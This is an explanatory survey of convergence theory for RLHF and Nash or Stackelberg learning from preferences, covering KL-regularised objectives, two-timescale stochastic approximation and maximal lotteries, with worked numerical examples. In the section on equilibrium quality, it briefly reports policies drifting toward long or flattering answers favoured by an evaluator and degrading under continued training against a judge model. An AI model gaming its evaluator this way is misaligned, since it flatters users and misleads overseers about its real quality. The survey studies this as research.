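# Convergence guarantees for game-theoretic learning from preferences

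## Preferences, policies and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for turning a language model that only continues text into one whose answers people like. People compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a second model to those comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers call the language model the policy, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The evaluator is whatever scores or compares the policy's answers during training.

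In theory this sequence has an end, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers in production rarely run it only once, and that they keep updating both the comparison data and the evaluator. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the policy's answers become the evaluator's next training data and the retrained evaluator changes what the policy trains towards, so each learner changes the other's target.

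The usual argument that the loop converges assumes that one of the two learners adapts so much faster that it has effectively settled before the other moves. The alternative is to model the interaction as a game, work out its equilibrium in advance, and prove that a training procedure reaches it.

### Comparisons and evaluators

The raw data consist of a prompt x, two answers y and y', and a record of which answer a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such records into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that

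P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and four points 98%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A reward model is a network that supplies these scores. Developers fit it by maximising the probability of the recorded choices under the formula, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

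A preference function takes two answers, y and y', and returns P(y beats y') directly, without a hidden score. Its only constraint is that P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) add to one. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) lists two ways to build one: train a classifier on the comparisons, or instruct an existing language model to act as judge. Either can represent cyclic preferences (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no single score can reproduce.

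Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point to another difference in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, one that matters more in a loop. Unless the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers the data contain, because each answer's score is an implicit comparison with all the other answers. The ideal preference function is the share of people who would pick y over y', regardless of how the pair was chosen. They acknowledge that some of the dependence returns with finite data and an imperfect network.

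Some pairwise evaluators in current use stay fixed during training, while others change. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a frozen copy of the starting model compares answers two at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of the other answers to the same prompt that it beats. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy judges pairs of its own attempts at software tasks, so every policy update also changes the evaluator. Every ten training steps, the researchers checked the policy's judgments against an outside model's on 200 comparisons. Agreement mostly stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 F1 (1 is perfect) and fell somewhat at later checkpoints, although task performance kept improving.

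### The KL-penalised objective

Take the easy case first, a reward model that never changes. Maximising its score and nothing else would be a mistake, since a reward model is accurate only for the sort of answers it learned from. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for straying:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Work such as *Which Pairs to Compare for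 LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still starts from this objective.

Its solution has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add to one. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with the reference probabilities and rewards below.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | π* at β = 10 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
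| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 | under 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | under 0.001 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.34 | over 0.999 |

At β = 1 the formula multiplies 0.6 by 1, 0.3 by e (about 2.72) and 0.1 by e² (about 7.39). That gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their total of 2.15 gives the column in the table. B is now the most likely answer, even though C is the best, because B started out three times as probable as C. This policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a net of 0.77. The unchanged reference policy would net 0.50. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for a net of about −0.30.

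Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. Taking logarithms of the solution gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry reward difference, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

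When r is fixed, there is exactly one best policy, and it does not change. Proving convergence is then an ordinary optimisation problem, conceptually simple though hard in practice with neural networks. The conceptual difficulty arises when r depends on the behaviour of the policy or an opponent.

### Games and their equilibria

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add to the same total. In the preference game, two players each pick a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred, so the payoffs add to one. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) note in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that when each player's payoff includes a KL penalty, the best response is the exponential formula above with the reward r(x, y) replaced by the win rate of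 y against the opponent's policy.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium policy of the preference game wins at least half the time against every other policy. Adding the KL penalties for both players gives a slightly different game, whose solution is called the regularised equilibrium. The penalties make the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. Following Munos and colleagues, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) concludes from this that the regularised game has only one equilibrium.

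In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating the follower's best response. Matching pennies shows how the outcome can depend on what the follower observes. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. When they move simultaneously, the Nash equilibrium is for each to show heads with probability one half, and the first player wins half the rounds. If the first player leads and the follower sees the coin, the leader loses every round. If the follower learns only the leader's odds of showing heads, the leader chooses even odds and again wins half the rounds.

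Both versions appear in work on language models. In the game studied by Pásztor and colleagues, the follower policy conditions its response on the leader's actual answer. They prove that a unique Stackelberg equilibrium exists when both penalties are positive and the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, which is retrained on the distribution of answers the policy produces. Their game is not constant-sum, since the reward model is trained to minimise its own prediction error, not to lower the policy's score. It is a bilevel problem because the policy's objective depends on the solution of a second optimisation, the fitting of the reward model.

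Training stops short of an exact equilibrium, so a proof needs a measure of how far the policy is from one. Exploitability is the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against a policy exceeds one half. If that opponent wins 58% of the time, exploitability is 0.08. Many theorems instead use the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating. When both players use the same policy in a symmetric game, the gap is twice the exploitability, or 0.16 in this example. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to payoffs that include the KL penalties.

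### The average policy and the last policy

Suppose two players of matching pennies learn by shifting gradually towards whatever has been winning. The first leans towards heads, the second responds by leaning towards tails, the first follows to tails, and the second moves back to heads. They can chase each other like this for ever. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a broad family of learning rules behaves this way in zero-sum games: almost every run comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. (The regularisation in their title smooths each player's updates. It does not change the payoffs, as a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy does.)

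Yet the average over the whole chase is close to even odds. This is average-iterate convergence, in which the mixture of all the strategies produced in training approaches equilibrium, though the latest strategy may not. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the latest strategy itself approaches equilibrium. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), Freund and Schapire (1999) showed that when both players use multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, their average play approaches the value of the game, and Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed that the last iterate diverges.

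Averaged strategies behave well because their duality gap depends directly on the players' regrets. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over T rounds and what the player actually earned. When we add the two players' regrets in a zero-sum game, their actual earnings cancel, leaving exactly T times the duality gap of the averaged strategies. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) state this identity for a wider class of games in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the duality gap of the averaged strategies must shrink to zero, even if the individual strategies do not converge.

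The argument holds only if the payoffs stay the same from round to round. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, found that when payoffs vary periodically, even the average can fail to converge, although the equilibrium stays the same. This result does not carry over directly to a retrained evaluator, because their payoffs change on an outside schedule, while the evaluator changes in response to the policy. It is still a reason to be cautious about applying fixed-game theorems to a loop in which the evaluator changes.

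An average policy is also impractical for a language model. Sampling from the mixture means picking one of the past policies at random for each prompt and generating the answer with it, so every past policy has to be available. DeepSeek lists its V4-Pro model at 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single copy takes 1.6 terabytes and a thousand copies take 1.6 petabytes. Averaging the networks' weights takes little compute, but the resulting network generally does not give the average of their answer distributions; Munos and colleagues use a moving average of weights only as an approximation. Zhou and colleagues call the storage and running costs of the true average prohibitive, and most developers would presumably agree, since they want to release the model they have at the end of training.

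Cai and colleagues reserve the term "last-iterate" for guarantees that hold at every step T. If a theorem covers only a final step T fixed in advance, a procedure can satisfy it by running an averaging method for T − 1 steps and outputting the average at step T.

### How fast

Convergence is linear when the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, as in 0.9^T. Under slower guarantees, the error bound shrinks like 1/T or 1/√T. The usual regret bounds give the 1/√T rate for an average of the iterates. These rates require very different numbers of steps to reduce an error of 1 to a given level.

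| Target error | 0.9^T | 1/T | 1/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 88 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 0.000001 | 132 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The constants also matter, and they usually involve β. Munos and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium and their latest policy by 8 / (β²(T + 1)). Reducing that bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 8 million at β = 0.01. In the linear rate of Zhou and colleagues, the error is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each step, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 459 steps at β = 0.1 and about 4,600 at β = 0.01, so linear convergence can be slow when the penalty is weak.

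The amount of work per step also varies. Some algorithms define each new policy as the exact solution of an inner optimisation problem. A neural network can only approximate that solution with many gradient updates, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the errors accumulate. Tiapkin and colleagues count updates separately from comparisons, which cost money if people supply the labels.

### Three questions in one word

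A statement that some method "converges" may answer any of three questions, and an answer to one leaves the others open.

The cycling results show that under simple learning rules in zero-sum games, the latest policy need not settle. A flat loss curve is weak evidence that it has, because in the preference game a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time, whether it has stopped changing or is cycling.

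A learning algorithm can converge without reaching the equilibrium of the game as originally specified. Gauthier and colleagues argue that standard iterative RLHF has this problem because the usual policy update treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's answers will shift the next reward model. For linear reward models, they explicitly derive a suboptimal equilibrium, distinct from the Stackelberg equilibrium, where this process can end. A milder version of the problem occurs in the preference game. A KL penalty makes fast last-iterate convergence much easier to prove, but the policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game. Cai and colleagues note that coming within ε of an equilibrium of the original game this way requires shrinking the penalty in proportion to ε, which raises the number of steps to roughly log(1/ε)/ε and loses the linear convergence rate.

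How good an equilibrium is depends on the evaluator. A Nash policy is one that no rival beats more than half the time according to the evaluator. If the evaluator favours long or flattering answers, so will the equilibrium, and a faster algorithm will only get there sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a four-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge model that reasons before it answers. The policy climbed to 803 on a separate "Gold" Elo rating, then fell to 501 by step 460 as training against the judge continued. A policy that used an off-the-shelf judge in the same mode was at 542 at that step. The experiment did not test whether either run was near an equilibrium, so it is only indirect evidence about the quality of equilibria.

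## The two-timescale argument for a learner and its evaluator

The two-timescale argument relies on the evaluator adapting quickly enough to stay close to the best evaluator for the current policy. The policy updates then effectively ascend a fixed function of the policy's parameters.

The two-timescale argument is older than language models. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analysed two coupled noisy updates through a related differential equation. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) applied the idea to a policy (the actor) that learns alongside an estimate of how well it is doing (the critic). The critic usually learns faster than the actor.

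### The theorem and its conditions

Write x for the parameters of the slow learner and y for those of the fast one. At step n,

x_{n+1} = x_n + η_n [g(x_n, y_n) + noise]

y_{n+1} = y_n + κ_n η_n [h(x_n, y_n) + noise],

where g and h are the average directions of the two updates. The ratio κ_n grows without limit or, equivalently, the slow step divided by the fast step tends to zero. A typical choice is a slow step of 1/n and a fast step of 1/n^0.6. The ratio is then n^0.4, which is 16 after a thousand steps and 251 after a million.

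In the time y takes to move appreciably, x hardly moves. We can therefore treat x as a constant and approximate the fast learner by y' = h(x, y), where the prime means the rate of change over time. Suppose this equation has a single resting point, λ(x), which y approaches from any start. Over the longer time in which x moves, we can then replace y by λ(x), which leaves x' = g(x, λ(x)). If this equation also has a single resting point, x*, which x approaches from any start, then (x, y) converges to (x*, λ(x*)) with probability one.

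Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the conditions:

- For every x, the fast equation has a unique, globally attracting equilibrium λ(x), and λ is Lipschitz: a small change in x moves λ(x) by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The slow equation x' = g(x, λ(x)) has a unique, globally attracting equilibrium too.
- The functions g and h are Lipschitz. The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squared size of the parameters.
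- Both step sizes shrink to zero, slowly enough that each sums to infinity and quickly enough that their squares have a finite sum.
- The parameters stay bounded with probability one.

The condition on the slow equation amounts to assuming that the policy would converge if its evaluator were perfectly adapted at every moment. The theorem shows that an evaluator that only adapts quickly works just as well in the limit. The theorem also assumes boundedness, which Borkar remarks usually needs a separate proof.

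### Three systems with two variables

Without noise and with very small steps, the two updates become a pair of differential equations. If κ is constant and each learner has one parameter, every solution of this linear pair converges to the resting point if and only if the coefficient matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant.

Take first a slow learner that is unstable by itself:

x' = x − y, y' = κ(2x − y).

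If y stood still, x would run away from it at ever greater speed. But y heads for 2x, and if it were always there, the slow equation would be x' = x − 2x = −x, which decays to zero. The trace is 1 − κ and the determinant is κ, so the pair converges only if κ exceeds 1. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, x takes these values:

| Time | x at κ = 0.5 | x at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 0.41 |
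| 2 | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −4.10 | −0.0001 |
| 10 | 16.0 | under 0.00001 in size |

At κ = 0.5 the correction from y comes too late, and the pair spirals outwards, growing about elevenfold with each turn. At κ = 5 it spirals in. Convergence here requires timescale separation, but a modest, constant amount is enough.

In the bilinear game, no amount is enough:

x' = −y, y' = κx.

This is matching pennies near even odds, where x and y are the deviations of the two players' probabilities from one half. The quantity κx² + y² is constant, so the pair circles the same ellipse forever. Raising κ from 1 to 100 makes it circle ten times as fast. The theorem does not apply because the fast equation has no resting point when x is fixed at a nonzero value, and y keeps growing in magnitude. With finite steps, simultaneous updates move the pair away from equilibrium, increasing its distance by 64% every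 hundred steps at κ = 1 and η = 0.1.

Now add a penalty of strength β for each player:

x' = −βx − y, y' = κ(x − βy).

The trace is −β(1 + κ) and the determinant is κ(1 + β²), so this pair converges for every positive β and every κ, including κ = 1. Regularisation therefore makes the pair converge, which separating the rates could not do. Regularisation can also replace part of the separation in the unstable system x' = x − y, y' = κ(2x − y). Subtracting βx from the slow update lowers the threshold for convergence from κ > 1 to κ > 1 − β, so with β = 0.6 the system converges at κ = 0.5.

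The penalty has to be reasonably strong, though. In the penalised game at κ = 1, simultaneous updates converge only if η is below 2β/(1 + β²). With the best step size, cutting the distance a hundredfold takes about 930 updates at β = 0.1 and 92,000 at β = 0.01. The number of updates grows as 1/β², whereas under the extragradient rate of Zhou and colleagues it grows as 1/β at a given step size, so some of the increase comes from the update rule and not from the game.

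*Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) makes the corresponding distinction for noisy updates. If the two equations are globally stable when run together at the same rate, ordinary stochastic approximation with one step size will solve them. Two timescales are meant for pairs that are unstable at equal rates but become stable once one equation runs fast enough.

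### When a finite ratio is enough

A ratio that keeps growing doesn't help someone choose two learning rates. Several results show that a constant ratio can be enough for convergence, at least for gradient descent-ascent, in which x moves down the gradient of a shared objective f(x, y) while y moves up it.

The right solution concept here is a strict local minimax point. At such a point, y is a local maximum of f for the given x, with strictly negative curvature, and x is a strict local minimum of f when y plays its best reply. The slow player is in effect a Stackelberg leader. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), by Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, gives the example f = −x² + 5xy − y². If y stayed at zero, x could lower f by moving away from the origin, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But y replies with 2.5x, which turns f into 5.25x², so x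 does best to stay at zero. By the trace test, descent-ascent reaches the origin in this example only if κ exceeds 1.

Jin and colleagues proved that as κ grows, the stable points of descent-ascent become exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from possible degenerate cases where f is flat in some direction of y. They also proved that no single value of κ works for every function. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) showed in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that every strict local minimax point has its own finite threshold for κ, above which it is stable, and that a regular critical point that is not minimax has no such threshold. Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every κ, which is why κ did not matter in the penalised game.

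*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) gives a worst-case value for the threshold. Let L bound the second derivatives of f near the solution, and let μ be the curvature in the fast player's flattest direction. A ratio of order L/μ is sufficient, and for some functions no smaller ratio works. If the flattest direction has a thousandth of the greatest curvature, the ratio may have to exceed 1,000. An earlier analysis required the square of L/μ, which would be a million in this example. Beyond the threshold, the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to the ratio, so raising the ratio further only slows convergence.

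A penalty on the fast player increases μ and so reduces the timescale separation needed. This fits the trade-off between regularisation and timescale separation that Fiez and Ratliff report from training generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Li and colleagues trained such networks successfully with equal learning rates, so the worst case is not necessarily typical.

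These are good results, but they are local, so they apply only when training starts near the solution. They also concern zero-sum games, which fits methods such as StackelbergGDA, where two policies play each other, better than it fits a reward model that minimises its own prediction error. The threshold is also impractical to compute for a real model. Fiez and Ratliff obtain it from the eigenvalues of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two players' parameter counts, which is 10^18 for two networks of a billion parameters each. In practice, developers would have to find a workable ratio by trial.

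### Rates and bounded parameters

For linear systems, Dalal, Szörényi and Thoppe (2019) proved finite-time convergence rates in *A Tale of Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning with the Tightest Finite-Time Bound*. They used step sizes of n^(−a) for the slow learner and n^(−b) for the fast one, with 0 < b < a < 1. With high probability, the slow learner's error shrinks like n^(−a/2) and the fast learner's like n^(−b/2), up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that these rates are tight. From some finite time onwards, neither rate depends on the other learner's step size. To keep the parameters bounded, they projected them back into a ball at increasingly rare steps (the 3rd, 26th, 255th and so on).

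Dalal and colleagues conclude from this that, judged by the rate alone, one would choose equal steps close to 1/n, which raises the question of why to separate them at all. The unstable system above gives one reason, since it circles and never converges at κ = 1. But where equal rates are already stable, the case for separating them has to rest on the constants, and they leave that question open.

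Nonlinear systems can be slower because errors in y that average to zero may still push x in one direction if x responds to them nonlinearly (Sarkar and Aggarwal, 2026, *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*). For example, an error can average to zero while its absolute value does not. With a slow step of order 1/n and a fast step of order n^(−b), the slow learner's mean squared error is of order 1/n plus n^(−b(1+ρ)), where ρ runs from 0 for a rough response to 1 for a smooth one. Ignoring constants, at b = 0.6 and ρ = 0 the error after a million steps is about 0.00025 instead of 0.000001. At ρ = 1 the slowdown disappears. Sarkar and Aggarwal prove that the plain update cannot avoid the slower rate in the worst case. In a simplified model, they remove the slowdown by adding a third variable, of intermediate speed, that estimates the push and subtracts it. This correction requires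 observing the nonlinear part of the response separately, which an ordinary training loop does not allow.

Borkar's original theorem assumed that the parameters stay bounded. Later proofs established this only for independent noise or under other restrictions, or enforced it by projecting the parameters back into a fixed region. The most general recent advance is *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proves both boundedness and convergence, with probability one and without projection, when the noise comes from a Markov chain. In such a chain, each data point depends on the one before, as successive states do in reinforcement learning.

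Their key step is to bound the fast parameters by the largest slow parameters seen so far:

|y_n| ≤ K(1 + max over m ≤ n of |x_m|).

Most earlier proofs tried to use the current slow parameters, a stronger requirement that Mahadevan and colleagues could not establish in this setting. They use the weaker bound to argue by contradiction. If the parameters grew without limit, dividing them by their largest size so far would give a rescaled path that increasingly follows a limiting differential equation, which pulls the path towards zero. The parameters therefore could not have kept growing.

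It matters that the result holds with probability one. Mahadevan and colleagues reject an earlier proof of almost sure convergence because it inferred boundedness on each run from boundedness on average. For example, a quantity that equals √n with probability 1/n at step n, and is otherwise zero, has a mean square of 1 at every step. But if the draws are independent, almost every run will eventually exceed any given bound.

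Mahadevan and colleagues apply their theorem to give the first proof of almost sure convergence for TDC(λ) with linear function approximation. TDC(λ) estimates the value of one policy from another policy's data. The theorem gives no rate, and they leave actor-critic methods to future work. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives finite-time rates under Markov noise, but for an algorithm with projection.

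### The assumptions against training practice

**Constant steps.** Training runs are finite, and a developer who picks two learning rates and decays them on the same schedule keeps their ratio κ constant. *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, 2024) studies constant steps in linear systems. The parameters settle into a fixed distribution around a slightly wrong point rather than converging to a single point. The slow learner's variance is proportional to its own step η, but part of its bias is proportional to the fast step κη. Raising κ while holding η fixed therefore makes the policy less accurate, because the evaluator's noise affects it more. Averaging the later iterates and extrapolating across step sizes removes much of the error. In linear systems, constant steps reduce accuracy somewhat but preserve stability, provided both steps are small enough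 and their ratio is large enough.

**Adaptive optimisers.** I know of no reason to expect the usual theorem to carry over unchanged to Adam, the optimiser behind much language-model training.

Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so multiplying a loss by ten barely changes the steps. The effective step-size ratio between the two learners therefore depends on the data, differs across parameters and drifts during training, so learning rates of 10^(−5) and 10^(−6) do not establish that κ is 10. The theorems above assume step sizes fixed in advance. Adam's running averages are also extra variables with their own timescale (about a thousand steps at the common decay setting of 0.999), and a proof would have to include them.

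A reward model has no unique best setting of its parameters. Adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry fit unchanged, and swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every score the same. In the direction of the constant shift, the curvature μ is zero and the bound L/μ is infinite. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that two-timescale descent-ascent can avoid some minimax points that are not strict. When the fast equation has several equilibria, Borkar (2024) guarantees only that the slow learner approaches an invariant set, which may contain cycles.

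Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy. It is harmful when two reward models fit the comparisons equally well but differ on answers the policy has not yet produced.

Data from the policy are a smaller obstacle if the policy generates fresh answers at every step, because the original theorem requires noise that averages zero given the current parameters but lets the noise distribution depend on them. Stored comparisons from earlier policies are harder to handle because they depend on the history of training. Kwon and colleagues and Mahadevan and colleagues both assume a Markov chain that runs independently of the learners. Borkar's 2024 analysis lets the chain depend on the parameters, but it assumes boundedness and gives no rate. None of these results addresses the separate problem that the policy's updates don't account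 for its influence on the next reward model.

In iterative RLHF, developers often freeze the reward model while the policy takes many steps and retrain it afterwards, which makes the policy the fast learner. The KL penalty helps a good deal here because it gives each fixed reward a single best policy that varies smoothly with the scores. How smoothly depends on the penalty's strength, β. Raising one answer's score by 0.1 relative to another's multiplies the odds between them by 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. With a weak penalty, a small revision of the reward model therefore moves the policy's target a long way, so the reward model has to change more slowly for the policy to stay close to its target.

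## The game between two policies under a fixed preference function

If the evaluator never changes, it does not matter how fast it could adapt. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues first posted in 2023, begins by fixing it. Developers fit a preference function to recorded comparisons by ordinary supervised learning. They then leave it alone and look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

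π* = argmax over π of min over π' of P(π beats π').

P(π beats π') is the probability that an answer drawn from π is preferred to one drawn from π', averaged over prompts. The inner minimum is π's win rate against its strongest opponent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a trade-off in which dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption makes the optimisation problem harder.

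### A cycle with three answers

Pásztor and colleagues compare solution concepts on a population with three types of annotator. Take one prompt, three answers, and these shares:

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 0.35 | B, C, A |
| 0.25 | C, A, B |

Each annotator has consistent preferences, but the majority preferences of the population form a cycle. A beats B with probability 0.65, because the first and third types prefer A. B beats C with probability 0.75, and C beats A with probability 0.60. A policy that always gives the same answer therefore loses to some opponent at least 60% of the time.

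The equilibrium has to randomise. By Pásztor and colleagues' formula, which holds when no type makes up more than half the population, each answer's probability is one minus twice the share of the type that ranks it second. That gives A 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3. The win rates against this mixture are:

- A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.50
- B: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.50
- C: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

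A policy's win rate is an average over its answers, so every possible opponent wins exactly half the time.

B gets the least weight even though it has the highest average win rate. Against an answer picked uniformly from the three, B wins 53% of the time, A 52% and C 45%. B's average is high because it beats C by a large margin, but a policy that always answered B would lose to A 65% of the time.

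### Maximal lotteries and the von Neumann winner

Voting theorists have long known this solution as a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over candidates that expects at least as many votes as its opponent when compared with any other lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, credit Fishburn (1984) with the proposal and Kreweras (1965) with an earlier version that counts only which candidate wins each pairing. The margins of victory form the payoff matrix of a symmetric zero-sum game, and the maximal lotteries are its equilibrium strategies.

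Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, reached the same solution while studying web search, where users' choices between two rankings of results are more reliable than absolute ratings. Most earlier work on learning from such duels had assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other head to head, which the A, B, C example lacks. Dudík and colleagues instead defined the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. It always exists, and where there is a Condorcet winner it picks that option every time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, made the link to language models explicit by proving that the objective of Nash learning, without KL penalties, yields the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

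One property that carries over is that duplicating an answer doesn't change the probabilities of the others, which is important for text because almost every answer has close paraphrases. If we add A', a paraphrase of A that ties with it and fares the same against B and C, the average win rates over the four answers become 51% for A and A' and 49% for B and C, so the duplicate moves first place from B to A. In equilibrium, A and A' together keep the probability of 0.5 that A had, and the probabilities of B and C stay the same. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies both a strong form of this property and the condition that if two electorates both choose some lottery, the merged electorate chooses it too.

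Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a self-play method from the Nash family by training copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to name a favourite colour. In their simulated population, three in five people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and the other two ranked red first, then green, then blue. RLHF answered red almost every time, because red has the most pairwise wins in total, while the self-play method answered blue. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the self-play method gave each colour about a third of the time, and RLHF answered green. The experiment confirms that the two methods have different targets, but with one prompt and three one-word answers, it is little evidence of whether training reaches those targets on realistic tasks.

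The diversity argument for the equilibrium is weaker than it may look. Munos and colleagues correctly point out that near a cycle, a tiny shift in the population can flip the reward-maximising answer, whereas the equilibrium moves smoothly. But if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives that answer and never the one the other 49% prefer. Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner. They cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% with fifty.

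### Why an equilibrium exists, and why one policy can play both sides

Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which each player has finitely many options and may randomise among them. The preference game meets these conditions when answers have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many possible answers. The highest win rate the first player can guarantee therefore equals the lowest win rate to which the second player can limit it.

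The guaranteed win rate v is one half. The two players have the same options and the same evaluator, so the second player can also guarantee itself v. Their payoffs add to one, and by the theorem their guarantees do too, so 2v = 1. No opponent beats a policy π* that achieves this guarantee more than half the time. If both players use π*, then, neither gains by switching.

One policy can therefore fill both roles. Swamy, Dann and colleagues prove this as a lemma in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), then show that one learner playing against itself can replace two separate learners. They present this as a way to avoid the instability of adversarial training and the need to keep a second model in memory.

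The theorem requires the set of policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. The set of all distributions over answers is convex, but the set that one network can produce by varying its weights generally isn't. For such a set, the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium in which the players randomise between networks. Swamy and colleagues assume a convex policy class, and most analyses avoid the issue by treating the policy as a table with a free entry for every answer. This leaves a gap between the theorems and practice, though it may be modest for a network large enough to approximate most mixtures.

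### KL penalties and the fixed point

An equilibrium need not be unique. If people split exactly evenly between two answers, every policy is an equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt note that the maximal lottery is unique when there is an odd number of voters with strict rankings, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a fitted preference function, which isn't a tally of votes.

The KL penalties settle the matter. With a penalty for each player, the first player's payoff is

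J(π, π') = P(π beats π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The game is still symmetric, with value one half. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are both equilibrium policies. Then J(π₁, π₂) is at least one half, because π₁ guarantees that much against any policy, and at most one half, because no policy can get more against π₂. So π₁ and π₂ both get one half against π₂, which makes both of them best responses to it. But the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in the player's own policy, so there is only one best response, and π₁ and π₂ must be the same.

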